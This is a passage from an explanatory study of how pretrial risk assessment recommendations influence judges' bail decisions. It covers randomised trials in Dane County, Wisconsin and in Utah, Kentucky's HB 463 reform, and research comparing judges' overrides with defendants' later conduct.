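Nearly equal agreement rates can also hide racial gaps in who is recommended for detention and who is detained. In the southeastern county, judges followed the recommendation for 53% of defendants of colour and 54% of white defendants. But officers had recommended detention for 80% of defendants of colour and 66% of white defendants, and judges detained 41% and 28%, respectively.

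According to a reconstruction by Hochstedler Webb and colleagues, the tool used in Prince William County recommended detention for 19% of Black defendants and 7% of white defendants. Judges detained 59.5% of Black defendants and 45% of white defendants. The racial gap was about 12 percentage points in the recommendations and 14.5 points in the decisions.

### Why these rates don't measure influence

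Goh and colleagues say they can't tell whether judges looked at the assessment. Even a judge who departed from a recommendation may have been too busy to read it.

Judges can agree with most recommendations without being influenced by them, as in the earlier example of a judge who never saw them. An assessment can also have a large influence even when the agreement rate is low. If, without the assessment, New York judges would have granted ROR to only 15% of the violent felony defendants it recommends for ROR, then the actual rate of 30% would mean that the assessment had doubled those defendants' chance of ROR.

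Researchers can't easily tell from New York's records how often judges would have granted ROR without the assessment, because the records include no similar group of defendants whose judges received no recommendation. The city's pretrial agency has made recommendations since the 1970s. Defendants who refuse the interview or get a ticket instead have no recommendation, but they probably differ from other defendants in ways that matter to judges. Goh and colleagues suggest observing hearings or surveying judges to learn how often they refer to the assessment. That would help show whether judges use it, but a judge can mention a score without it affecting the decision.

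## Randomised trials of bail decisions in Wisconsin and Utah

In Dane County, Wisconsin, and four Utah counties, researchers gave judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in about half of cases, chosen at random, and withheld it in the rest. This created the comparison group that New York's records lack. In both states the PSA changed some decisions, although judges who received it rejected many of its recommendations.

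### How the Dane County trial worked

The Dane County trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated the PSA for every case. They gave the commissioner a printout of the PSA in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. Only the clerk knew which number came next, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group.

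A case number is unrelated to the defendant's record or charge, so the two groups should be alike on average. If bail decisions differ between the groups by more than chance would explain, the printout caused the difference.

The randomised design also separates the PSA's effects from those of other reforms, because those reforms applied to both groups. In 2016, Dane County cut the median wait between booking and the first hearing from 64.5 hours to 47.7, and during the trial it expanded text message reminders of court dates. A researcher comparing the years before and after 2017 could easily have credited the PSA with the effects of these changes.

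The trial tested the whole printout, which gave the scores, the facts behind them and the recommendation from the local decision-making framework (DMF). Prosecutors told Greiner and colleagues that prosecutors' searches of criminal records were sometimes less thorough than the search done for the PSA. A commissioner might therefore have learned from the printout of a conviction that the prosecutor had missed, and the trial can't separate the effect of that information from the effect of the scores.

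*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the final results, reports that the prosecutor and defence lawyer could also see the printout. Commissioners usually ordered a signature bond, which requires no payment up front, if the prosecutor agreed to one. So the printout may have worked partly by changing what prosecutors asked for.

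### Changes in Dane County's bail decisions

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report the decisions for 1,891 people from the trial's first year, counting only each person's first case. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) explains that people enter the trial again only if the police arrest them again, which may depend on the first bail decision. If the printout changed that decision, people with second cases might no longer be comparable between the two groups.

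| DMF recommendation | Commissioner's decision | Cases without the printout | Cases with the printout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Total | | 943 | 948 |

Without the printout, decisions matched the recommendation in 510 + 149 = 659 of 943 cases, or 69.9%. With it, they matched in 543 + 173 = 716 of 948 cases, or 75.5%. The printout therefore increased agreement by a net 5.6 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies by chance, is 2.0 points, so the true increase is probably between about 1.7 and 9.5 points.

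The change was larger when the DMF recommended cash bail. Commissioners followed that recommendation in 149 of 344 cases (43.3%) without the printout and 173 of 335 (51.6%) with it, an increase of 8.3 points. When the DMF recommended a signature bond, they followed it in 510 of 599 cases (85.1%) without the printout and 543 of 613 (88.6%) with it, an increase of 3.4 points that could be due to chance.

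A little of the overall 5.6-point increase in agreement is due to chance. The group with the printout had slightly more recommendations for signature bonds, which commissioners were likely to follow anyway. If both groups had had the same mix of recommendations, the increase would have been about 5.2 points.

### How an average can hide the effect

Imai and colleagues concluded in their first analysis of these cases that the PSA had "little overall impact" on decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also calls the average effect negligible. Both are right about the average. Commissioners ordered 705 signature bonds in each group, 74.8% of cases without the printout and 74.4% with it.

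But the average combines changes in opposite directions. When the DMF recommended cash bail, commissioners with the printout imposed it on 173 of 335 people, compared with about 145 if they had imposed it at the same rate as in cases without the printout. When the DMF recommended a signature bond, they imposed cash bail on 70 of 613 people, compared with about 91 at the rate without the printout. The printout thus led to about 28 more cash bails in the first group and 21 fewer in the second. At least 49 decisions changed, or about 5%, but the total number of cash bails rose by only seven.

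The PSA may also have affected women and men differently, even though it doesn't take sex into account. In Imai and colleagues' figures, women received signature bonds in 79% of cases without the printout and 84% with it, while the rate for men fell from 74% to 72%. Imai and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, which seems right, since there were only about 200 women in the group with the printout and 200 in the group without it, and a gap of this size could easily be chance.

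The interim report by Greiner and colleagues, based on 2,262 arrests, found a stronger effect on consistency. The type and amount of bail varied less between cases when commissioners had the printout. That could make bail fairer if similar defendants were treated more alike, but commissioners could also have become more consistent by paying less attention to differences that mattered.

### The final results

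Danser and colleagues report on the full 30 months of cases, with two years of follow-up. They found "modest" but statistically significant changes in decisions, in the direction of the recommendations. Their example is people with a new-arrest score of 5 on the PSA's six-point scale:

| Decision for people with a new-arrest score of 5 | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
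| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Cash bail above $500 | 23% | 25% |

The printout cut the share of these people who received signature bonds by 13 percentage points. Nearly all of those affected received low cash bail instead, and the two-point rise in higher bail wasn't statistically significant. Danser and colleagues chose this score as an illustration, though, so the effect at other scores may have been smaller.

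The printout didn't significantly change the share of people arrested for a new crime, which was 27% without it and 28% with it. Danser and colleagues also found no significant difference in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, or racial fairness.

They offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the PSA didn't separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, where people with higher scores missed court only modestly more often. The other is that bail itself rarely changes what people do. They estimate, for example, that about 95% of arrestees would behave the same way on a signature bond as on low cash bail, and that the other 5% would misbehave only on the signature bond.

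If that estimate is right, the trial could hardly have found a change in behaviour. The printout changed the choice between a signature bond and cash bail in about 5% of the first-year cases. If 5% of those people respond to bail, the printout would have changed the behaviour of 5% × 5% = 0.25% of arrestees, or one in 400. The net effect would be even smaller if the changes did not all push behaviour in the same direction.

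Days in jail are harder to explain this way, because cash bail can keep people in jail whether or not it deters them. But the commissioner's decision did not fully determine who stayed in jail. Some people with cash bail paid it and went free, and some with signature bonds stayed in jail because, for instance, immigration authorities had asked the jail to hold them. Defendants could also ask a circuit judge to review their bail. Greiner and colleagues report that few of these judges looked at the printout available to them. One who did, Nicholas McNamara, looked at the scores for missed court and new arrests and the events they were based on, but gave little attention to the recommendation.

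### The Utah trial

Utah's judges decided without a hearing, so any effect of the PSA printout must have come from the judge reading it, not from a prosecutor citing it in an argument. The researchers assigned people rather than cases to the two groups, so if a judge received the PSA for someone's first arrest, judges also received it for that person's later arrests. The trial left out some people with records from other states because Utah's software couldn't read those records.

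In *Triage Score*, Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 first arrests. In Utah, "release" means release on recognizance (ROR). The table gives each combination as a share of all cases in its group.

| DMF recommendation | Judge's decision | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Release | Cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Not release | Release | 5.0% | 5.6% |
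| Not release | Cash bail | 29.0% | 30.3% |

In cases where judges did not get the printout, the DMF recommended release 66.0% of the time (13.3 + 52.7), and judges granted it in about 20% of those cases (13.3/66.0). With the printout, they granted it in about 28% (18.0/64.1). Seeing the recommendation led judges to release about eight more people out of every 100 for whom the DMF recommended release. Each group had more than 3,000 such people, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. An earlier version of the data, which Imai and colleagues presented in January 2026, gives almost identical rates of 20.0% and 28.3%.

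The printout had no visible effect when the DMF recommended against release. Judges imposed cash bail in about 85% of those cases without the printout and 84% with it. Their decisions already matched most of these recommendations without the printout, so agreement had less room to increase.

There is little sign that releasing more people led to more crime. About 16% of people were rearrested within two years without the printout and 17% with it. These figures combine the rearrest rates that Imai and colleagues give for each kind of case. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the group with the printout also had slightly more people whom the DMF had not recommended for release.

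### Harsher in one place and more lenient in the other

| | Dane County, without | Dane County, with | Utah, without | Utah, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Judge followed a recommendation to release | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
| Judge followed a stricter recommendation | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |
| Judge released the person, whatever the recommendation | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |

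(For Dane County, "release" means a signature bond.)

The printout raised judges' agreement with the DMF by about six percentage points in both Dane County and Utah. The difference between the two places was far larger, with Dane County's commissioners agreeing with the DMF 76% of the time and Utah's judges 48% of the time. The higher rate in Dane County therefore doesn't show that the tool had much more influence there.

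Part of Utah's increase is due to chance, because the group with the printout had slightly more recommendations against release, and judges' decisions usually matched those even without the printout. When both trials are adjusted so that their groups have the same mix of recommendations, the increase is about five points in each.

The changes went in different directions, however. Dane County's commissioners were already lenient, imposing cash bail less often than the DMF recommended, and the clearest effect of the printout there was more cash bail for people with high scores. Utah's judges were much stricter than the DMF, and the printout made them more lenient. The two places used the same scoring formula but different local tables. Whether a court should expect the PSA to reduce its use of cash bail therefore depends on how its judges decide without it.

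Using the adjusted figures, the printout removed about one in six disagreements between judges and the DMF in Dane County but only about one in 12 in Utah, even though Utah's judges had very little other information. Utah's judges also had many more chances to change their minds, because they disagreed with the DMF in more than half of cases. The two places also differed in their laws and local habits, so this doesn't prove that hearings make judges more open to a score. But having little information didn't lead Utah's judges to follow the recommendation automatically.

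### Whether the decisions became more accurate

Following a tool more often will improve judges' decisions only if the tool is right in cases where they would have been wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested this in Dane County by counting two kinds of error. They treated a signature bond as an error if the person then missed court or was arrested, and cash bail as an error if neither would have happened on a signature bond.

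Nobody can observe errors of the cash bail kind directly, because of the selective labels problem. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls this the core problem that the study addresses. Random assignment gives a way around this. The share of people who would behave well on a signature bond should be the same in both groups. If fewer of them receive signature bonds in one group, then more of them must have received cash bail there. So researchers can calculate the change in errors without knowing the total:

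change in error rate = change in signature bonds followed by misconduct − change in signature bonds followed by good conduct

In Imai and colleagues' first analysis, 218 of 943 people (23.12%) received a signature bond and missed court without the printout, compared with 221 of 948 (23.31%) with it, a rise of 0.19 percentage points. The share who received a signature bond and attended court fell 0.59 points, from 51.64% to 51.05%. The error rate for missed court dates therefore rose by 0.19 + 0.59 = 0.78 points.

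That is effectively no change, and Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the printout didn't detectably improve decisions. But the margin of error on this simple comparison is about seven points in either direction, so the printout could have made decisions somewhat better or worse without the effect being detectable in the trial.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked what would have happened if the DMF had made the decisions alone. No case in the trial was decided this way, so they calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. For missed court dates and violent arrests, the DMF alone made significantly more errors than commissioners did, whether or not the commissioners saw the printout. It recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well. A large language model tested as a replacement for the judge also did worse. *PNAS* published the study in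 2025.

This result depends as much on Dane County's local table, the DMF, as on the PSA scores. The DMF recommended cash bail for 36% of people, while commissioners imposed it on about 25%. Only about 6% were later arrested for a violent crime, so if the aim is to predict violence, almost every recommendation of cash bail will count as an error. A county that reserved cash bail for people with the highest scores would have made fewer such errors with the same PSA scores. The finding also doesn't apply to every court, since researchers elsewhere have found that most judges who override an algorithm do worse than the algorithm would have.

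The method also assumes that the printout could affect a person's conduct only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. That may not be quite true, because Dane County's pretrial office normally applied the supervision level that the DMF recommended when a case had a printout, and used its own judgement when it didn't. If closer supervision helped some people get to court, the comparison would mix that effect with the effect of bail.

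Counting errors also requires deciding how bad each kind is. For the Utah trial, Imai and colleagues considered how harmful cash bail is and whether it would have prevented a crime or made no difference. The more harmful they assumed cash bail to be, the more often the decisions made with the printout were better, because those judges imposed it less often. Under many other assumptions, the data couldn't establish which decisions were better. The trial therefore shows that the PSA made Utah's judges more lenient, but whether that was an improvement depends partly on how bad one thinks it is to jail people who would have behaved well.

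### The claim that judges don't rely too much on the scores

In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the Dane County trial as having "a null result" and conclude that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance". They also write that judges who received the PSA followed its recommendations 70% of the time, but that figure matches the cases in which commissioners did *not* receive it (69.9%). When commissioners received it, the rate was 75.5%. The mistake matters because the difference between the two rates is the evidence that the tool influenced decisions.

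"Null result" fairly describes the findings on rearrests, missed court dates and accuracy, but not those on decisions. The two are easy to confuse. Danser and colleagues write that the PSA "simply had no effect" in a passage about outcomes, two pages after reporting that it changed commissioners' decisions. A person with a score of 5 who had to find $500 because of the printout was affected whether or not the PSA changed the county's rearrest rate.

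The review's conclusion about over-reliance has better support, because commissioners and judges rejected the DMF's recommendations too often to have been routinely deferring to them. Commissioners who had the printout still ordered signature bonds for 48% of people for whom the DMF recommended cash bail. Utah's judges imposed cash bail on 72% of those the DMF recommended for release.

But judges can reject most of a tool's advice and still trust it too much in the cases where it changes their minds. The accuracy results can't rule this out. If the printout changed 5% of decisions and every change was a mistake, the error rate would rise by five percentage points, which is within the trial's margin of error of about seven. For the same reason, the trial can't rule out that every change was an improvement.

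The PSA's poor predictions in Dane County give some reason for concern. If people with high scores were only slightly more likely to misbehave, a 13-point fall in signature bonds for people with a score of 5 looks like too strong a reaction. However, commissioners couldn't have known this while the trial was under way, and they may have been reacting to the criminal record on the printout. The better test of automation bias uses cases where the rest of the file clearly contradicted the score. That would be difficult in Dane County, where much of the other information came from what lawyers said at the hearing. It should be easier in Utah, where Imai and colleagues obtained everything the judges saw, including the arresting officers' statements.

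### Few judges, who saw both kinds of case

The Dane County results come from very few decision-makers. Greiner and colleagues refer to commissioners in the plural, but an article in The Good Men Project, an online magazine, reports that a single judge held the hearings in the accuracy study. The standard error of 2.0 points accounts for chance differences between cases but not for differences between judges. Another commissioner might have ignored the printout or followed it much more closely. This is less of a concern for Utah's trial, which covered four counties, though all in one state court system.

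In both trials, the same judges decided cases with and without the printout. This keeps a strict judge from ending up in only one group, but judges may apply what they learn from the printouts to cases without them. A commissioner who sees on dozens of printouts that a missed court date in the past two years adds several points may start to give such dates more weight in every case. The cases without a printout would then no longer show how the commissioner would have decided if the county had never adopted the PSA, and the trial would understate the PSA's influence. Limiting the analysis to first arrests doesn't help, because the judge has still seen the tool before.

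Raji and Liu suggest that judges might also treat a tool differently when they receive it in every case. To simulate how such reactions could change a trial's results, Raji and Liu took the Dane County cases that had a printout and divided them among several imaginary judges.

In both trials, every judge who received a recommendation was free to reject it without penalty. The trials therefore measured how much influence an advisory recommendation had, but not how much more it would have had if judges had been required to follow it or give written reasons for departing from it.

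## Kentucky's bail reform and other before-and-after studies

Judges in the Wisconsin and Utah trials could reject a recommendation without giving a reason. In 2011, Kentucky's legislature required judges to consider a risk score and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, which judges could override only by giving a reason. The law took effect statewide on a single day, so researchers have had to estimate its effects by comparing decisions before and after that date.

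### What the law required

Kentucky legislators wanted House Bill 463 to cut the cost of a prison population that had grown by 45% since 2000. The bill's sponsors predicted gross savings of $422 million over ten years, in a statement that appeared alongside Preston's *Changes in Criminal Law or Criminal Procedure in HB 463* (2011), a summary for the state's public defenders. Preston expected most low- and moderate-risk defendants to be released before trial without paying bail. The bill passed 38–0 in the Senate and 96–1 in the House, according to the Kentucky General Assembly's record of *House Bill 463*.

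Under Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), the court "shall order" the release of defendants who pose a low risk of flight, are likely to appear in court and are unlikely to endanger anyone. They are released either on their own recognizance or on an unsecured bond, which they pay only if they break its terms. The same applies to moderate-risk defendants, except that the judge must also consider conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug testing.

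But the judge decides whether a defendant fits one of these descriptions, so a judge who thought someone with a "moderate" score was a serious flight risk could still set money bail. The 2011 section didn't mention the risk tool, although Preston told defenders that its use was required. By 2014, Section 431.066 of the Kentucky Revised Statutes required the court to "consider the pretrial risk assessment".

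Kentucky judges usually set bail by phone. According to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a judge only had to say a few words, such as "flight risk", to the court employee on the line to override the default recommendation. In a second guide, *Pretrial Release and HB463* (2011), Preston had already warned that courts might bend the new law to fit their existing practices, and he urged defence lawyers to appeal often.

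### A jump that faded

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the law professor Megan Stevenson studied what happened after Kentucky's bail reform law took effect. In the following months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, as The Intercept (2020) reports, and the rise was larger for people with low or moderate risk scores.

The share of people who got out of jail before trial rose much less, because many people who get money bail pay it. Suppose judges release ten defendants without payment instead of setting a cash bond, and seven of them would have paid the bond. All ten are better off, but only three more people leave jail. A legislature that wants emptier jails should therefore look at how many people are released as well as the kind of bail judges set.

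By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial 13-point increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Ashley Spalding of the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy had also noticed judges overriding the assessments.

The statutory default was still in force in 2016, but that wasn't enough to keep judges following it. Some of the decline may have other causes, though. Kentucky replaced its own risk tool with the PSA in July 2013, so judges were responding to different scores at the end of the period than at the start. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) stress that the effects of these tools depend on how judges use them. Some legislators have since tried to limit judges' choices further. The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to pretrial release* (2025) would have restricted money bail to certain high-risk defendants, but the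 bill's last recorded action was referral to a committee in February 2025.

### How the racial gap grew

Stevenson found that judges in rural counties, where most defendants are white, changed their bail decisions more than judges in cities did. This widened the statewide gap between white and Black defendants, and could have done so even if every judge had treated the two groups the same.

Some invented numbers show how. Suppose release without money bail rises by 20 percentage points in rural counties and five points in cities, for defendants of every race. If 80% of white defendants and 20% of Black defendants are in rural counties, then the average increase is

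- for white defendants, 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 points
- for Black defendants, 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points

The gap grows by nine points because some judges followed an optional recommendation more readily than others, even though no judge favoured anyone.

Differences between counties may not be the whole explanation. In slides on the same reform, Albright reports that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. Showing that individual judges treated the two groups differently requires a comparison like this within counties, or preferably within each judge's own cases.

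### When the score gets credit for other reforms

Courts usually make other changes when they adopt a risk tool. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, began using the PSA in 2014 as part of a wider reform. Redcross, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in an evaluation for the research organisation MDRC, found that release without money bail became more common afterwards. But the largest change was in the first bail decision, which a magistrate made soon after the arrest, before the PSA report was available.

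The magistrates hadn't seen the scores, so they were probably responding to the county's other policy changes, or to a general expectation that they should set less money bail. In a simple before-and-after comparison, much of this change would have looked like an effect of the PSA.

Weak comparisons are common in this research. In a meta-analysis, *Impact of risk assessment instruments on rates of pretrial detention, postconviction placements, and release*, Viljoen and colleagues (2019) found that places that used risk tools locked up slightly fewer people on average. When they removed the studies with a high risk of bias, the reduction was no longer statistically significant.

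That result is a reason to distrust the average reduction, but it doesn't show that risk tools have no effect on judges. Removing studies leaves less data, which makes a real effect harder to detect. An average across places can also hide changes in opposite directions, like the harsher decisions in Dane County and the more lenient ones in Utah.

Kentucky's law has the same problem as Mecklenburg County's reform, because it changed much more than bail recommendations. For example, it told police to issue citations instead of arresting people for many misdemeanours, which removed some of the easiest cases from judges' workload. To measure the effect of the recommendations, a researcher needs a comparison group of defendants who didn't get one but whom the rest of the law affected equally.

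### Separating the recommendation from the score

Albright found such a group in the high-risk defendants. The law recommended release without money bail for people with low and moderate scores but made no recommendation for people with high ones. It also didn't change how the scores were calculated. Judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before June 2011, so for many judges only the recommendation was new.

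The tool in use at the time, the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, had 12 yes-or-no questions. A pretrial officer, who worked for the court, interviewed the defendant, added up the points and phoned a judge within 24 hours of booking. The judge heard about the defendant and the alleged crime, and decided within a few minutes. A total of 0 to 5 points was low risk, 6 to 13 was moderate and 14 to 24 was high. The judge heard only the risk level, not the total.

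A hypothetical defendant with a settled address and a job scores 13 points: 7 for another pending case, 2 for an earlier misdemeanour conviction, 2 for a missed court date and 2 for a history of drug abuse. The judge hears "moderate" and, from June 2011, a recommendation against money bail. A prior felony conviction would add one point, and the judge would then hear "high" and get no recommendation, although the predicted risk is nearly the same.

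The legislature chose 14 as the cut-off as a matter of policy, not because the formula required it. About 90% of defendants scored below 14, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. A cut-off of 4 would have matched that rate and produced much stricter recommendations from the same predictions.

Albright used about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, leaving out offences for which the law now called for a citation. She first compared the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk ones, a method called difference-in-differences. Anything else that made judges more lenient towards everyone in June 2011 should have affected the high-risk group too. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, among low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants.

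If 90% of defendants gain 15 points and the rest gain nothing, the overall increase is 13.5 points, close to the 13 that Stevenson found.

Even so, judges followed only about 46% of the recommendations to release people without money bail. The change was still larger than the roughly eight points in Utah's trial.

### Cases near the cut-off

People with a score of 2 differ from people with a score of 18 in many ways, so Albright also compared defendants just above and just below each cut-off. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often judges granted release without money bail to those just below.

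| Cut-off | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (only the lower side gets the recommendation) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low to moderate (both sides get the recommendation) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The 6.5-point gap at the moderate–high cut-off existed before any recommendation did. Judges were already more lenient when they heard "moderate" than when they heard "high", and people just above the cut-off were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences remained after the law, so subtracting the old gap from the new one removes them and leaves 6.2 points. Judges granted release without money bail to 16% of people with a score of 14, so 6.2 points is a relative increase of almost 40%.

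The law required pretrial officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which they could skip before. Some of the 6.2 points could therefore come from judges hearing "moderate" in cases where they previously wouldn't have heard any level.

Albright used the other cut-off to estimate how often that happened. The recommendation is the same on both sides of it, so the gap there depends on whether judges hear the risk level. The gap before the law was 7.9/9.9, or about 80%, of the gap after it, which suggests that judges had been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. The effect of the recommendation is then

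recommendation effect = 6.2 − 0.20 × *L*

where *L* is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". If that label accounted for the whole of the earlier 6.5-point gap, when judges used it in only 80% of cases, *L* would be 6.5/0.80 = 8.1 points. If the label had no effect, *L* would be zero. The recommendation effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which Albright reports as a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions for cases near the cut-off. (Her March 2024 draft gave 50%, a figure that still appears in some accounts of the study.)

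The 30–40% range is less certain than it looks because it depends heavily on the 80% figure, which comes from less than three months of data before the law. If judges had been using the risk level in only half of cases, the same calculation would put the lower end at about zero. That is hard to believe, since it would require felony convictions to have no effect on bail.

A simpler check supports the finding. Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who scored zero, meaning they had no earlier convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. A judge doesn't need a tool to see that such a person is low-risk, yet release without money bail rose in this group too, by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

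A recommendation that judges could override with a few words therefore seems to have changed their decisions even when they already knew the score. The trials in Dane County and Utah couldn't isolate this effect, because the printout gave judges the scores, the criminal record and the recommendation together. The finding means that a court can't tell from a tool's predictions alone how much the tool will influence decisions.

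Albright cites two other studies that support the same conclusion. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) found that sentencing guideline recommendations affected the sentences judges gave even when a miscalculation had made them too high or too low. Hausman (2024) found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency's tool stopped recommending release, but the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the study can't isolate the effect of the recommendation. The 2012 study is better evidence because an arithmetic error contains no information about the defendant.

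### Who gets the blame

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge from blame when a released person commits a crime. She told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". In her earlier draft, she called this "reputational cover".

In her model, a judge sets money bail when

chance of misconduct × blame for it > chance that bail keeps the person in jail × cost to the judge of jailing them

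Suppose a defendant has a 30% chance of misconduct, and the judge expects 10 units of blame if it happens. The expected blame is 3 units. Suppose also that money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge considers as bad as 5 units of blame. The expected downside of money bail is then 2.5 units, so the judge sets it. If a recommendation to release cuts the blame for misconduct from 10 units to 8, the expected blame falls to 2.4 units, and the judge releases the defendant even though the judge's estimate of the risk is the same.

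Some evidence suggests that judges think this way. Albright cites reports of New York judges saying in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone, and part of the criticism was that the bail didn't fit the risk assessment. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon after. This shows that judges respond to public scrutiny, but because it concerns advice to detain, it doesn't show that advice to release makes them feel safer releasing people.

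### Other reasons the judges may have changed

Albright's results fit the blame explanation, but she didn't measure blame, and several other explanations would produce much the same pattern.

The judges may simply have been obeying the law. The statute said that courts "shall order" release, which is much stronger than a printed recommendation. Some judges may have felt bound by it or wanted to avoid the appeals that Preston was encouraging. If so, a recommendation from a county committee or a software company might have much less effect than one from a legislature.

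Judges may also have learned something about risk from the recommendation, although Albright assumes that a judge who has heard "moderate" learns nothing more from being advised to release the person. A judge can't tell from the word "moderate" whether the chance of misconduct is 15% or 40%. A judge who hears that legislators want moderate-risk people released may reasonably conclude that the risk is lower than it sounds. This inference can't easily explain the change for people with a score of zero, whose risk was never in doubt.

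The law's other bail rules are harder to dismiss. It capped bail for many misdemeanours at roughly the fine plus court costs, and it credited jailed defendants $100 a day towards their bail. Neither rule applied to defendants the court found to be a flight risk or a danger to others. So money bail became less effective for holding low- and moderate-risk defendants in particular, and some judges may have stopped using it. Excluding the offences affected by the citation rule doesn't remove this problem, and neither does the check on people with a score of zero, because all of them faced misdemeanour charges.

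The blame explanation also doesn't easily account for the later fading. In 2016 the statute still let judges blame the legislature when a release went wrong, yet many had gone back to setting money bail. Perhaps they had learned that the public blamed them anyway. Albright's data end in June 2013, too early to test that.

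## Overrides compared with what defendants did next

When Kentucky's judges went back to setting money bail, they may have been correcting bad recommendations or replacing good ones with mistakes of their own. They were free to do either because the recommendations were advisory. To find out which is more common, researchers have to compare overrides with what defendants did after release, but they can't observe what people who stayed in jail would have done if released.

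Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) worked around this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They estimated that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the risk tool when they overrode it, and 10% did better. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 reports the same figures.

### The judges and their overrides

The study covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city had developed its own risk tool and tested it on local defendants. The tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention only for people with a 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of cases, and recommends release for everyone else, often with regular check-ins.

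Judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report. The report gave the scores and the recommendation, along with facts the tool doesn't use, such as the defendant's address, the details of the charge and any concerns the pretrial officer had noted. Hearings generally took less than five minutes, and prosecutors almost never attended.

Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. The tool still seems to have influenced them, because the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the cut-off where the recommendation switches to detention. The score on the report also changes from 5 to 6 there, so the drop combines the effects of the score and the recommendation.

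The override rates don't always reflect what a judge intended. Angelova and colleagues counted people as released if they paid money bail and as detained if they didn't. If a judge sets a high bail for someone with a risk score of 6, expecting it to keep the person in jail, but the family pays it, the release counts as an override of the recommendation to detain.

### Comparing judges with the tool at the same release rate

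A judge may override a tool because they want to release more or fewer people than it recommends, even if they accept its risk ranking, or because they disagree with the ranking itself and would release different people.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss court or are arrested again. The judge's misconduct rate is 12/80 = 15%. Comparing this directly with the tool's rate would be unfair to the judge if the tool recommended releasing only 70 people, because it could leave out more of the risky ones. Angelova and colleagues therefore asked what would have happened if the 80 people with the lowest scores had been released instead. If 10 of them would have missed court or been arrested again, the tool's rate is 10/80 = 12.5%.

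effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate

In this example, the judge's discretion raises the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points. A judge who overrode the tool only to release more people, and released them in order of their scores, would get a zero. (In Dane County, where the framework alone did worse than the commissioners, the researchers compared the two at different rates of cash bail.)

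The selective labels problem arises because the judge in the example may have jailed some of the 80 people with the lowest scores. Angelova and colleagues used other judges' cases to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. Judges in this city work rotating shifts, so defendants arrested at a given time are assigned to judges almost at random. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, including the kinds of people a stricter judge would jail.

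The calculation has three steps:

1. Take all defendants with scores at or below some cut-off. For each judge, work out the share released and the misconduct rate among those released.
2. Plot the judges as points on a graph, draw a straight line through them, and extend it to an imaginary judge who releases 100% of the group. The misconduct rate at that end of the line is the estimate for the whole group.
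3. Repeat this for other cut-offs, to get an estimate of the tool's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

Without the comparison between judges, the researchers could have concluded only that somewhere from 0% to 98% of judges did worse than the tool, because they would have had to allow for every possibility about how jailed people would have behaved if released.

Extending the line is the weak point of this method, since few judges release everyone. Angelova and colleagues checked this by extending each line only to the release rate of the most lenient real judge, then allowing for the best and worst possible outcomes beyond it. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool.

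### Judges, the tool and a lottery

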